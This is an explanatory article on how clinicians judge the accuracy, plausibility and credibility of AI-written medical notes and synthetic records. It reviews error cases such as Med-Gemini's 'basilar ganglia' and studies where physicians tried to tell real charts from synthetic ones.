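# How clinicians judge whether machine-written medical documents are accurate and plausible

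## What experts are asked to judge when a machine writes a medical document

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write medical documents about both real and invented patients. For real patients, AI scribes listen to a consultation or read its transcript, then draft the note of the visit. Similar tools draft discharge summaries, which tell the next clinician what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. Researchers and teachers want documents about invented patients because privacy rules keep most real records out of their reach. A clinician usually judges whether either kind of document is good enough to use, and the value of that judgment depends on what the clinician is asked.

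In May 2024 Google researchers presented Med-Gemini, a family of models adapted for medicine, in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*. One sample output, a report on a head CT scan, contains the finding "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, but there is no structure called the basilar ganglia. The researchers had labelled the report correct. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the error, but Bryan Moore, a neurologist, did when he read the published paper.

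Google treated the phrase as a misspelling. In a caption in the company's announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) explain that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and that the meaning is unchanged. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, told The Verge that the two-letter difference was "a big deal". Michael Pencina of Duke Health thought the error was more likely a hallucination than a typo.

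Google may well be right about the scan. If it does show an old infarct in the basal ganglia, the model found something the original radiologist missed but gave it the wrong name. Most neurologists would understand what the model meant, but a hurried reader might think the problem was in the territory of the basilar artery, which doctors treat differently. The report's next sentence rules out infarction, though a radiologist might take that to mean a recent one. The wording alone can't show whether Google is right, so someone has to look at the scan.

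### Who relies on a clinical note

A clinical note is the written record of a patient's visit or hospital stay, which clinicians keep for later care. The first person to read it is often the doctor who wrote it, months later and with little memory of the visit. Colleagues, pharmacists, billing staff and, increasingly, patients read it too. According to Imperial College London, GPs depend on discharge summaries for diagnoses, test results and follow-up plans, and a missing item can leave a gap in care just as the patient goes home. Few of these readers were present for the care described, so they will notice a false statement only if it conflicts with something else they know.

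Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes an otherwise healthy man in his twenties in London who went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An AI tool called Annie then produced a summary for his GP practice that left out the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain, breathlessness, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. He later received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the diabetes entry. The summary also gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. Anyone would question that address, but the doses would have looked ordinary to a reader who didn't know the patient.

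### Documents with a source and documents without one

The man could show that the summary was wrong because he had other records to compare it with. A draft is machine-written text about a real patient that a clinician has not yet edited and signed. A reviewer can always check its statements in the same way, against the recording, transcript or chart it was written from.

A synthetic record is a machine-written note or chart that does not document a real visit, and usually the patient is invented too. Suppose one describes an invented woman of 58 whose potassium rose to 5.9 after she started a new blood pressure tablet. A reviewer cannot check whether her potassium was really 5.9, because there was no blood test, but can judge whether such a tablet could raise potassium that far, whether the doctor in the record responded sensibly, and whether the record contradicts itself. If a researcher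 gave the model a list of facts to include, the reviewer can also check that they appear, but this measures how well the model followed instructions, not whether the record is accurate about a real visit.

Even for drafts, accuracy means matching the source, which is narrower than truth because sources can be wrong or incomplete. Shah told The Verge about a note in which someone had entered a cancer-positive pathology result as negative. An AI tool then read the notes and repeated the error. A summary of that chart could match its source perfectly and still be dangerous. A true finding can also be missing from the source, as when a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen without comment and the recording doesn't capture what the doctor found. For this sort of reason, Bahamonde (2026) insists in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that an unverified statement is not necessarily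 false.

### Accuracy, plausibility and credibility

A document is accurate if its statements match its source. It is plausible if it describes a patient and a course of care that could exist. It is credible if an expert reader believes it, rightly or wrongly.

Take a man who tells his doctor that he gave up metformin, a common diabetes drug, last spring. If the draft contains "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily", the sentence is plausible and false. Now take "Acute appendicitis, with the appendix on the left". The appendix normally sits on the right, and most doctors would suspect a slip of the pen, but in a patient born with mirror-reversed organs the sentence can be true. (Strictly, whatever has happened could happen. In practice a reviewer judges plausibility by how well the text fits what they know of medicine, and a rare truth can fail that test.)

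Whether a document seems credible depends as much on the reader as on the text. The term "basilar ganglia" names a structure that does not exist, but it was credible enough to be published. A reader who is tired or trusts the software will believe more than a suspicious one.

### Kinds of error

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, carried out its study *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) because patients had complained about errors in their records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports some of the cases Healthwatch collected. These cases illustrate most of the ways a draft can fail.

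- A fabrication is a statement with no support in the source. One scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue their Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported another, about a drug the patient had never taken.
- An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source and missing from the document. A consultant told a patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and the summary left the instruction out.
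- A wrong statement concerns something the source does cover, and gets it wrong. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had it.
- Misplaced text is correct in itself and sits in the wrong part of the note. A mother's breast cancer under the patient's own medical history is an example, and a reader who trusts the heading will come away with a false belief.

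The Next Web describes its cases as real sentences that came out slightly wrong, with no hallucinated facts. That description fits the demyelination result but not the Prozac example.

"Hallucination", the usual word for a fabrication, has no fixed meaning. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, apply it to any sentence in a note that the transcript does not support, including reversed negatives and invented causal links. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, reserve it for faulty output that could alter a clinical decision. If a draft says the patient arrived by bus and nobody mentioned a bus, that is a hallucination under the first definition but probably not under the second. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range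 from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Interpreting any of these rates requires knowing the review standard, the rule for what counts as an error.

### Why a model fills a gap

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its basic training adjusts it to give high probability to whatever came next in real text. Kim and colleagues trace hallucination to this objective, which favours likely wording over truth. For example, a template may have a heading for the chest examination when nobody examined the chest. In the notes the model learned from, clinicians often wrote something like "lungs clear" under that heading and seldom left it blank, so the model is most likely to write a normal finding that nobody made.

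Developers use prompts to discourage models from filling gaps with likely details. Asgari and colleagues tried prompts that instruct the model to add nothing from outside the transcript and to write "not mentioned" where the transcript lacks the information. Such instructions make invented details less likely but do not rule them out. These details are hard for reviewers to detect by reading the document alone, because the model adds what is typical, which is also what a doctor expects to see.

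### Four ways of putting the question

The simplest task is to label each record in a mixed set as real or machine-made. This real-or-synthetic test needs no source document, so it suits synthetic records. It can expose odd phrasing, impossible treatments, or an illness that unfolds too neatly. If clinicians do no better than chance, they find the records credible. The metformin sentence would pass this test. Clinicians can also identify machine-made notes by their punctuation even when every fact is right, so neither result shows whether the medicine is correct.

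Alternatively, an expert can rate the whole note, usually from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, organisation and correctness, as in the PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument). Ratings are quick to collect and can capture problems that an error count misses, such as a note that has no mistakes but is tedious to read. But a score doesn't show where the errors are, and one dangerous line among forty good ones may lower the score by only a point, or not at all. The problem is worse when raters never see the source, because their accuracy score can only reflect how believable they found the note.

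The Med-Gemini team tried to base its ratings on how reports would affect patient care. Radiologists compared a machine-written report with the original report for the same image, in random order and without knowing which was which, and judged whether each would lead to correct management of the patient. By design, this method penalizes a missed old fracture that wouldn't change the patient's care less than a missed collapsed lung.

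Marking errors statement by statement takes far longer and requires comparing the document with its source in both directions. The reviewers for Asgari and colleagues checked every sentence of the note against the transcript to find fabrications and wrong statements, then every sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. This method can't detect errors in the source itself or true findings that the doctor never said aloud. Reviewers can still check synthetic records line by line, but only for contradictions and unsound medicine.

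In ordinary practice, clinicians edit the draft and sign it. Guidance from NHS England, last edited in May 2026, requires people who use AI scribes to check the text before adding it to the record, and makes them responsible for its correctness. Unlike outside reviewers, the signing clinician was there and knows what they felt when they pressed on the abdomen. Researchers can compare the draft with the signed version and count the changes, but some changes will be matters of taste rather than corrections. If a sentence is unchanged, it may be correct, or the clinician may not have read it. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, speaking to The Verge, pointed to automation bias, in which people become complacent because a system is right most of the time.

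The London summary shows another way that counting edits can mislead. A doctor speaking for the NHS told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake, got distracted, and saved the original version by accident. Anyone comparing the draft with the filed text would have found no edits and might have concluded that the reviewer was satisfied.

### When two experts disagree

All of these methods rest on human verdicts, so researchers also measure inter-rater agreement: how far independent reviewers give the same verdict, beyond what chance would produce. The raw percentage of agreement misleads when errors are rare, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

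kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors each flag 10% of the sentences in a set of notes and agree on 85% of all sentences. If each flagged at random, both would flag a sentence 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

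Kappa is low here despite 85% agreement because the two doctors mostly flag different sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, each doctor flags 100, and they disagree on 150. Of the 175 sentences flagged by at least one doctor, only 25, or one in seven, are flagged by both. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each doctor flagged half the sentences, because chance agreement would then be 50%.

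The Med-Gemini team compared its seven radiologists with the two chest specialists among them, using a weighted form of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Two readers had kappas below 0.2, which the team described as "none to slight agreement", and it dropped their scores. This made the remaining verdicts more consistent, but the final percentages no longer reflect that two of the seven qualified radiologists had seen the reports quite differently. A high kappa also doesn't show that reviewers are right, because two doctors who both believe the same fluent falsehood will agree perfectly.

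### The human baseline

People make these errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human-written note contains, on average, at least one error and four omissions. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* describes a study that compared emergency doctors' notes with the care they gave. The headline is probably too broad, because the study appears to have concentrated on the list of symptoms asked about and the physical examination, two sections that hospital software often fills with ready-made text. Pharmacy Business reported a survey of 1,800 adults in England in March 2025, in which 23% had seen mistakes or missing details in their medical records.

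An error count for a machine means little without one for people doing the same job. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a study of the notes that pass a patient from the emergency department to the next team, reviewers rated the model's notes 4.52 out of 5 for correctness on average, and physicians' notes 4.90. Physicians' notes earned the top mark in 91% of ratings, against 65% for the model's. Without the physicians' scores, 4.52 would look close to perfect. The scores can be compared because the study rated both sets of notes on the same scale. A human error rate from another study, with different patients and a different review standard, would not allow the same comparison.

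## Physicians trying to tell synthetic records from real ones

Researchers who build synthetic records often judge them with the real-or-synthetic test. The test is quick and yields a single number, the share of labels that the physicians got right. If that share is close to 50%, they tend to report that their records are realistic.

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), published in September 2026 from Carnegie Mellon University, describes 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits between them, created to test medical AI on long charts. A real chart holds only what the staff wrote down, so if a model misses a diagnosis, the fault may lie with the model or with the chart. When the patient is invented, the designers know what is wrong with him. But a model's score on invented charts is of little use unless they resemble real ones, so the team asked physicians to compare the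 two.

### How exam questions become a chart

The source material was 7,003 practice questions like those American medical students use to prepare for their licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese language model, listed the diagnoses and findings in each question, and software looked these up in standard medical code lists. Kimi also divided each question's text into the usual sections of a hospital note, with instructions to copy the wording exactly and add nothing.

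A program then grouped questions that could describe the same patient. The sex had to match, the ages had to be close (within seven years for people aged 36 to 60), and the habits couldn't conflict, so a lifelong non-smoker in one question couldn't be a smoker in the next. Each new question also had to share a diagnosis with one already in the group. This left out 1,401 questions that had no match or lacked an age or sex.

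Kimi wrote new material only after this. It gave each patient a profile, with a job, a family history and regular medicines, and put the visits in order. For most visits after the first, it rewrote the history of present illness, which explains why the patient has come, to mention what had happened before.

One of the patients is a man of 58 made from three questions. He comes to the emergency department with a perforated appendix and septic shock. Eight months later he is back, confused, with dangerously high blood sugar, and eight months after that he is in intensive care because he cannot clear carbon dioxide from his blood. The program joined the three questions because all of them involved type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury. He has had a bad run, but nothing in it is impossible. The profile does list an earlier appendectomy, which sits oddly with an appendix that then perforates.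 (Appendicitis can recur in a stump left behind by surgery, or Kimi may have meant the operation that followed the perforation.)

Of the 59,964 note sections in the collection, 31,531 trace back to a section of an exam question, presumably written by people who know medicine. When a physician takes one of these charts for real, some of the credit belongs to the exam writers, so the result doesn't carry over to a chart that a language model writes from scratch.

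### Making the real charts match

For comparison, the team used the records of five real patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records with identifying details removed. In their original form, these records have blanks where names used to be, shifted dates, and laboratory results in shorthand. They look so different from the synthetic records that physicians could have told the two apart by layout, without reading the medical content.

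The team therefore used fixed rules to convert the real charts to the synthetic format. The rules put the text into the same 18 kinds of section in the same order, moved the dates to between 2020 and 2024, and either filled each blank with an invented name or dropped the clause containing it. They also spelled out the names of laboratory tests, gave each result its own line with units and a normal range, wrote vital signs as sentences, and kept only the conclusion of each radiology report.

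Then the team removed sections that only one set of charts could have. They took social history out of the synthetic charts, because MIMIC-IV blanks it, and took demographics and the assessment and plan out of the real ones. They also cut the later admissions from any chart that exceeded a shared length limit.

The rules did not change the doctors' own sentences, and the samples in the paper still differ in style. The real note uses clipped phrases such as "Mild nausea last night but none now" and "No CP or SOB" (no chest pain or shortness of breath). It also contains a misspelled cancer term, "olignometastatic". The synthetic note uses full sentences, such as "His wife mentions that he often has difficulty initiating urination".

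The test would have been worthless without some conversion, but the conversion also removed useful evidence. It dropped the assessment and plan, where a doctor writes down what they think is wrong and what they mean to do about it. If invented medicine is inconsistent, the inconsistency is likely to show there. The team presumably could not keep the section because exam questions mostly stop before that point, leaving the student to supply the answer. The physicians were therefore comparing symptoms, findings and test results, with most of the reasoning gone. The rules also erased habits that a hospital doctor would recognize at a glance, such as the way colleagues abbreviate a blood panel.

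The published sample of a converted chart still begins "[redacted] is a [redacted] man", although the rules should have repaired the blanks. The team may have put them back for publication, since the MIMIC-IV licence limits what anyone can reprint. If the physicians saw the blanks, they had a strong hint that a real name had been removed.

### What 53 right answers out of 100 can show

Ten licensed physicians each labelled the same ten charts, five real and five synthetic, in a different random order. They got 53 of 100 labels right, 26 of 50 for the real charts and 27 of 50 for the synthetic ones. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit this result, is 43% to 63%. The physicians answered "real" 49 times, so as a group they did not favour either answer.

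The ten physicians also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa statistic to more than two reviewers by counting how many pairs gave a chart the same label, was −0.05. With answers split 49 to 51, two physicians labelling at random would agree 50% of the time. This kappa means that they agreed about 47.5% of the time, which corresponds to a vote of about six to four on a typical chart. An obvious giveaway in a chart would have led most of them to vote the same way and raised kappa, so these charts probably had no cue that everyone recognised.

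When physicians said they were 80% sure, they were right only 52% of the time, and when they said 100%, they were right 70% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that greater confidence did not reliably mean greater accuracy. Confidence may have been a better guide at 100% than at 80%, but the 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels it is based on. Guessing would get at least seven of ten labels right about one time in six, but at least 35 of 50 right only about one time in 300.

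One physician labelled nine of the ten charts correctly. If ten people guessed by flipping coins, the chance that at least one would do that well is about one in ten, so this is weak evidence of skill. Testing that physician on another ten charts would have been worthwhile.

The result rules out easy detection, because a score as low as 53 would be very unlikely if physicians could generally spot these charts three times out of four. It doesn't rule out modest skill. If their true accuracy were 60%, a test with 100 labels would show a statistically significant difference from chance less than half the time.

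Failing to find a difference also does not show that there is none. To show that, researchers set a margin in advance, say ten points either side of 50%, and check whether the data rule out everything outside it. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from about 45% to 61%, so the result would narrowly fail. Park and colleagues use this kind of equivalence test elsewhere in the paper, to check whether it matters which language model writes the notes, but not for the physicians' results. They describe the synthetic records as "indistinguishable from real" in the heading but, probably by a slip, as "not reliably indistinguishable" further down. The second description is closer to what can be concluded from 100 labels.

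### Ten charts are very few

The number of charts is a bigger problem than the number of labels, because only five synthetic charts represent a collection of 1,268. If 45% of the collection had a flaw that any doctor would notice, a random sample of five would still include no flawed charts about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even if doctors couldn't tell any of the five from real charts, nearly half of the others could still be obvious fakes. The sample also wasn't random, because the team picked synthetic charts that matched the real ones in specialty, sex, age and length.

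Adding physicians wouldn't fix this. If each of the ten physicians had read a different set of ten charts, the team would have collected the same 100 labels for about the same effort and covered 100 charts. But it couldn't have calculated kappa, which requires several people to read the same chart. Having two or three physicians read each chart would have let the team calculate kappa and still cover more charts.

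The 53% result could mean that synthetic charts look real, or that converted real charts look synthetic. The physicians labelled 24 of the 50 real-chart readings "synthetic", and a hospital chart with no plan, no demographics and unusually tidy laboratory results might well seem odd to a physician. To separate the two explanations, the team could have included a few real charts in their original form, or a synthetic chart with a gross error planted in it. If the physicians had missed the planted error too, the result would have reflected the readers or the screen more than the charts.

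Park and colleagues suggest that the realism comes from the charts' clinical content rather than from imitation of any one hospital's style. Their test can't determine whether this is true, because they gave both sets of charts the same format and the physicians had little chance to react to differences in it.

### A pass mark of 30 percent

Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from small tests of this kind before. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested GatorTronGPT, an early medical model that researchers at the University of Florida and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained partly on 82 billion words of the university's clinical notes. They took 30 passages from real notes, gave the model the first 15 tokens of each, and had it continue for up to 512 tokens. They then cut the real passages to the same maximum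 length, removed the formatting, and mixed the two sets. An endocrinologist and a cardiologist, who both co-wrote the paper, read all 60 passages.

On average, the two physicians correctly labelled 36.7% of the synthetic passages and 61.7% of the human ones. This means they answered "human" for 63.3% of the synthetic passages and 61.7% of the human ones. They were more accurate on the human passages because they answered "human" more often than not, and their answers carried almost no information about who had written the text.

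The team reported that GatorTronGPT had passed because physicians took its text for human more than 30% of the time. That threshold seems to go back to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying a machine after five minutes of conversation. He was forecasting progress, not setting a standard for medical text. Under a 30% rule, a model can pass even if physicians correctly identify 69% of what it writes. GatorTronGPT did much better than the rule required, but an abstract could also say that a model "passed" if it barely met the threshold.

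On a scale of 1 to 9, the same two physicians rated the synthetic passages 7.00 for clinical relevance and consistency and the human ones 6.97. Yet Peng and colleagues write that the physicians found the model's texts to "generally lack clinical logic". One passage that both labelled human describes a woman with a lung nodule, in whom a single examination finds "a small hiatal hernia as well as a moderate-sized sliding hiatal hernia". A sliding hernia is the common type of hiatal hernia, so the sentence seems to report one hernia twice, at two sizes, though it reads smoothly enough that a busy person could miss this.

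Both physicians did recognise another passage as machine-made. It is a list of diagnoses and drugs that pairs varicose veins with a fentanyl patch (a powerful opioid) and bipolar disorder with a blood thinner. So readers can use medical nonsense as a cue when there is enough of it.

### Completeness as a sign of a human author

Tests in which physicians' answers varied with the text help show what physicians look for. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds records in stages from general knowledge of a disease, without starting from any real patient. The system outlines the disease, draws a patient's age, habits and circumstances from set distributions, and then writes the symptoms and examination results. It checks each stage and regenerates whatever fails.

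In 112 judgments, physicians attributed 60.7% of the synthetic records and 75.0% of the real ones to human authors. If half the judgments concerned real records, those percentages represent 34 of 56 and 42 of 56. With so few judgments, the 14-point gap could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be twice as large. The paper lists four physicians in its results section but two in its ethics statement.

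From the physicians' feedback, Lai and colleagues infer that readers take a complete, logically ordered record as a sign of a human author, and attribute gaps and messy formatting to a machine. On this account, physicians mistook a quarter of the real records for synthetic ones because real records are often messy, which would mean that the test penalises common features of real hospital charts. Completeness can't be the whole explanation, because physicians in the same project rated the synthetic records more complete than the real ones but called them human less often. Some other cue must have favoured the real records. An experiment could test the idea directly by deleting a few sections from a chart and seeing whether fewer physicians call it human, but the evidence so far is what physicians said about their own judgments.

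Agreement among these physicians was very high, at 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They seem to have shared an idea of what machine writing looks like that was only partly right. If four physicians read the same 28 records and nearly always agreed, their 112 judgments provide little more evidence than 28 would.

### Real notes that readers called synthetic

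In a test of LusoClin, a collection of synthetic notes in European Portuguese, readers doubted even the real notes. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) trained Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on Portuguese-language clinical text and used it to write 100,000 notes. They then invited medical professionals and third- to sixth-year medical students to label notes on a website. Each note had a 10% chance of being real and was otherwise synthetic.

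Lopes and Félix reported that evaluators called 67% of the real notes synthetic, but this figure covers only six of the 14 real notes. Two evaluators read each note. Among the real notes, both said "real" for two, both said "synthetic" for four, and they disagreed on the other eight, which Lopes and Félix left out of their percentages. Among the 57 synthetic notes, both said "synthetic" for 32, both said "real" for three, and they disagreed on 22.

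Counting every vote, the evaluators called real notes "real" in 12 of 28 votes (43%) and synthetic notes "real" in 28 of 114 (25%). They were suspicious of both kinds, but more so of the synthetic notes. Overall, 69% of their votes were correct, compared with the 80% they would have scored by answering "synthetic" every time.

The lopsided mix probably encouraged that suspicion, since a reader who has just seen several clumsy notes will expect another. The two readers agreed on 41 of 71 notes (58%), but two people who each say "synthetic" about 72% of the time will agree on 60% by chance, so kappa was −0.04.

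The evaluators were also at a disadvantage because they were at a Portuguese university and the real notes were Brazilian. The two recorded reasons for calling a real note synthetic were "Brazilian words" and "medical errors". Genuine Brazilian usage can look like a flaw to a Portuguese reader. For the synthetic notes, evaluators most often cited medical errors and a general synthetic feel (seven times each), then missing key information (six). The last complaint fits the idea that readers expect a human author to be thorough. Lopes and Félix afterwards replaced Brazilian expressions, restored missing accents and discarded over 40% of the notes, so the released collection should read better than what the evaluators saw.

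### Two neurologists who were hard to fool

Two neurologists did far better when given whole letters of a type they knew well. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to extract how often a patient has seizures from British epilepsy clinics' letters. They removed anything that might identify a patient from ten real letters. GPT-5 then rewrote these letters repeatedly, each time with a different description of the patient's seizures and new invented personal details. After automatic checks, 15,099 letters remained.

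Each neurologist read the same 60 letters and labelled each one as written by a doctor, synthetic but doctor-like, or synthetic and not doctor-like. Both recognised every real letter. One classified 98.3% of the letters correctly and the other 88.3%. These percentages imply that there were 30 letters of each kind, and that the first neurologist mistook one synthetic letter for a real one and the second mistook seven.

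They could also explain their judgments. They found the synthetic letters too thorough, like American records written with insurers in mind. The letters included blood tests and heart and lung examinations that a British epilepsy clinic seldom does at follow-up. They also overused the word "per", set some follow-up appointments implausibly soon, and told the story in too orderly a way. These readers took completeness as a sign of machine writing, whereas Lai and colleagues inferred the reverse. Both can be true because readers compare a document with what they are used to seeing, and a specialist who has read thousands of short, uneven clinic letters will distrust a perfect one.

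Repetition may also have helped the neurologists. Because the thirty letters came from ten templates, several must have shared a structure, and an attentive reader might have noticed the similarity. The neurologists didn't mention it, but people aren't always aware of what influenced their judgment.

Format may explain the difference between this result and the 53% for Synthetic Hospital, because the letters kept their natural form while the hospital charts had gone through a converter. This is only a reasonable guess, since the two studies also differ in the model, the kind of document and the readers.

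Synthetic letters that a neurologist can spot at once were still good enough to teach a model how doctors describe seizures. Gan and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 15,000 synthetic letters, and it then correctly sorted about 86% of 300 real letters into four seizure-frequency groups. The same model got 83% right after training on 1,481 real letters. The comparison favors the synthetic letters, which were ten times as numerous and came with worked explanations.

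### Cues that software finds and physicians miss

In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues in Geneva (2026) used several openly available models to produce medical reports in English and French, drawing on a collection of 4,212 reports from several specialties. Four certified physicians and five residents rated the machine-written reports 4.6 out of 5 overall. They then tried to tell these reports from human-written ones and were right 60% of the time, which was better than chance. Programs trained to classify text were right 98% of the time on the same task.

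One team reported performance near chance and the other above it, but the results are compatible because the 60% lies inside the interval of 43% to 63% for Synthetic Hospital.

The classifiers' score shows that the synthetic reports differed from the real ones in many ways. The differences may be as minor as how often a model uses one connecting word instead of another, which a physician reading for the diagnosis has no reason to track. When human readers can't tell the reports apart, the test therefore shows only that those readers didn't notice the differences.

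Rouhizadeh and colleagues conclude that hospitals should combine automatic detection with human expertise to keep patients safe. Detection would help against fraud, such as a forged report, but much less against errors. A classifier can identify a report as machine-written without determining whether it is right, and in a hospital that uses AI drafts, everybody already knows where the text came from.

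Five of the six tests let us directly compare how often readers accepted real and synthetic records. The gap between the two columns of percentages measures how well readers told them apart.

| Study | Readers | Real records called real | Synthetic records called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2 physicians | 62% | 63% |
| Park and colleagues | 10 physicians | 52% | 46% |
| Lai and colleagues | 4 physicians (2 in the ethics statement) | 75% | 61% |
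| Lopes and Félix | medical professionals and students | 43% | 25% |
| Gan and colleagues | 2 neurologists | 100% | 13% |

The first column of percentages varies slightly more than the second. Physicians accepted between 43% and 100% of genuine records as real, so the share of synthetic records they accepted is meaningful only when compared with the share of genuine records accepted by the same readers.

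### What a pass says about the medicine

A record that passes as real is credible to the physicians who read it, but the test doesn't measure accuracy, because they never see a source to check the record against. If someone edited a genuine discharge summary to change which kidney the surgeon had removed, physicians would still correctly call it human-written, even though the error could lead to a dangerous mistake in the patient's next operation.

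Medical soundness is a less clear case, because a physician who reads about an absurd treatment may well conclude that a machine wrote the record, as both did with the fentanyl patch for varicose veins. But an error counts against a record only if the reader notices it and takes it as a sign of a machine. Doctors make mistakes too, so a reader who spots a wrong dose could reasonably decide that a tired human wrote it, and the error would then help a synthetic record pass as real. An evaluator made the opposite mistake with the Brazilian note, calling it synthetic because of "medical errors."

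A synthetic record can be less realistic because it is sound, since real charts contain contradictions, gaps and mistakes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that Synthetic Hospital doesn't deliberately simulate any of these, and that its exam-based cases may under-represent rare or atypical illness. This may help a student learning to recognise appendicitis, but it is a serious limitation when testing whether an AI system can cope with a hospital's actual records, and the ten physicians' score of 53% doesn't remove it.

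Park and colleagues separately checked whether some of the medical content was correct, without asking anyone to tell real records from synthetic ones. Before the team built its map of how diseases relate to one another, a physician listed 119 relationships it should contain, such as the one between diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The finished map contained 111 of them, or 93%. Fifteen of those were there because the team had added physician-chosen links for relationships missing from the standard medical vocabularies, so the automatic method alone found 96, or 81%. The team has not yet measured how many false relationships the map contains, and the check did not cover the notes written from the map.

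## Clinicians reviewing the medical content of synthetic notes

Reviewers can also judge the medical content of a synthetic note without considering who wrote it. Because they have no source to check it against, they ask whether its diagnoses, tests and treatments make sense together and whether a colleague could use it. One early review of a now long-outdated model is still useful because the clinicians scored several qualities separately and the scores differed widely.

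### Discharge summaries written from lists of codes

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Many codes are so rare that software for assigning them has few examples to learn from. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024) used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to try to supply more examples. They took the lists of codes attached to real discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied the real charts for Synthetic Hospital, and altered them slightly. GPT-3.5 then wrote 9,606 discharge summaries for invented patients with those conditions and procedures.

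The database's rules forbid sending its records to an online service, so the model received only the official description of each code. It had to invent what had brought the patient to hospital, what happened first, what the tests had shown, and a social and family history.

Four clinicians, who were co-authors of the paper but had no part in developing the system, read ten of these summaries and the ten real ones whose codes had supplied the lists. They scored each summary from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect), with separate scores for common and rare conditions on two of the criteria.

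| Criterion | Real summaries | GPT-3.5 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, common conditions | 4.18 | 4.38 |
| Correctness, rare conditions | 4.35 | 4.53 |
| Informativeness, common conditions | 4.55 | 2.78 |
| Informativeness, rare conditions | 4.68 | 3.00 |
| Could such a patient exist? | 4.75 | 3.15 |
| Is the hospital course plausible? | 4.78 | 2.25 |
| Acceptable for clinical use? | 4.55 | 2.23 |

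Correctness here meant describing the patient's conditions and procedures accurately. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the doctors, probably because it copied every item on its list into the text, while doctors leave out what a colleague can infer. Informativeness covered the supporting detail, such as test results and medicines, which the model had to make up.

The clinicians found the patients more believable than the hospital stays. That makes sense, because each patient's list of conditions was a slightly changed version of a real person's, while the model generated the events of the stay.

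The clinicians' comments explain the low scores. GPT-3.5 mentioned everything it had been given, even a normal body mass index. It gave impacted ear wax and cataracts the same weight as critical illness, and it listed the complications of type 1 diabetes without connecting them. The clinicians described the results as collections of unrelated facts. One summary contains the phrase "Following a traumatic event" but never identifies the event. Another overemphasised a patient's anxiety disorder in connection with a faint and a facial fracture, a link the clinicians thought unlikely. Some wording, such as "anaemia, which was unspecified", came straight from the code list, although the prompt included an instruction to leave out the word "unspecified".

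Many of these faults arise because the input, a list of codes, has no dates, causes or order of importance. Falis and colleagues suggested giving the model the diagnoses in order, with times, and showing it real notes as examples.

The team hid which summaries were synthetic, but the clinicians could tell, so some of the low marks may reflect a dislike of machine writing. Any such dislike can't have been general, because they still gave the synthetic summaries high marks for correctness. They also disagreed about exact scores. Fleiss' kappa stayed below 0.4 on every criterion and was often negative, partly because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. (One reported value, −0.386, may be a miscalculation, because the minimum is −1/3 when four raters all score every document.) These disagreements are too small to explain the 2.5-point gap in the mean score for the hospital course.

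### Looking for faults and giving scores

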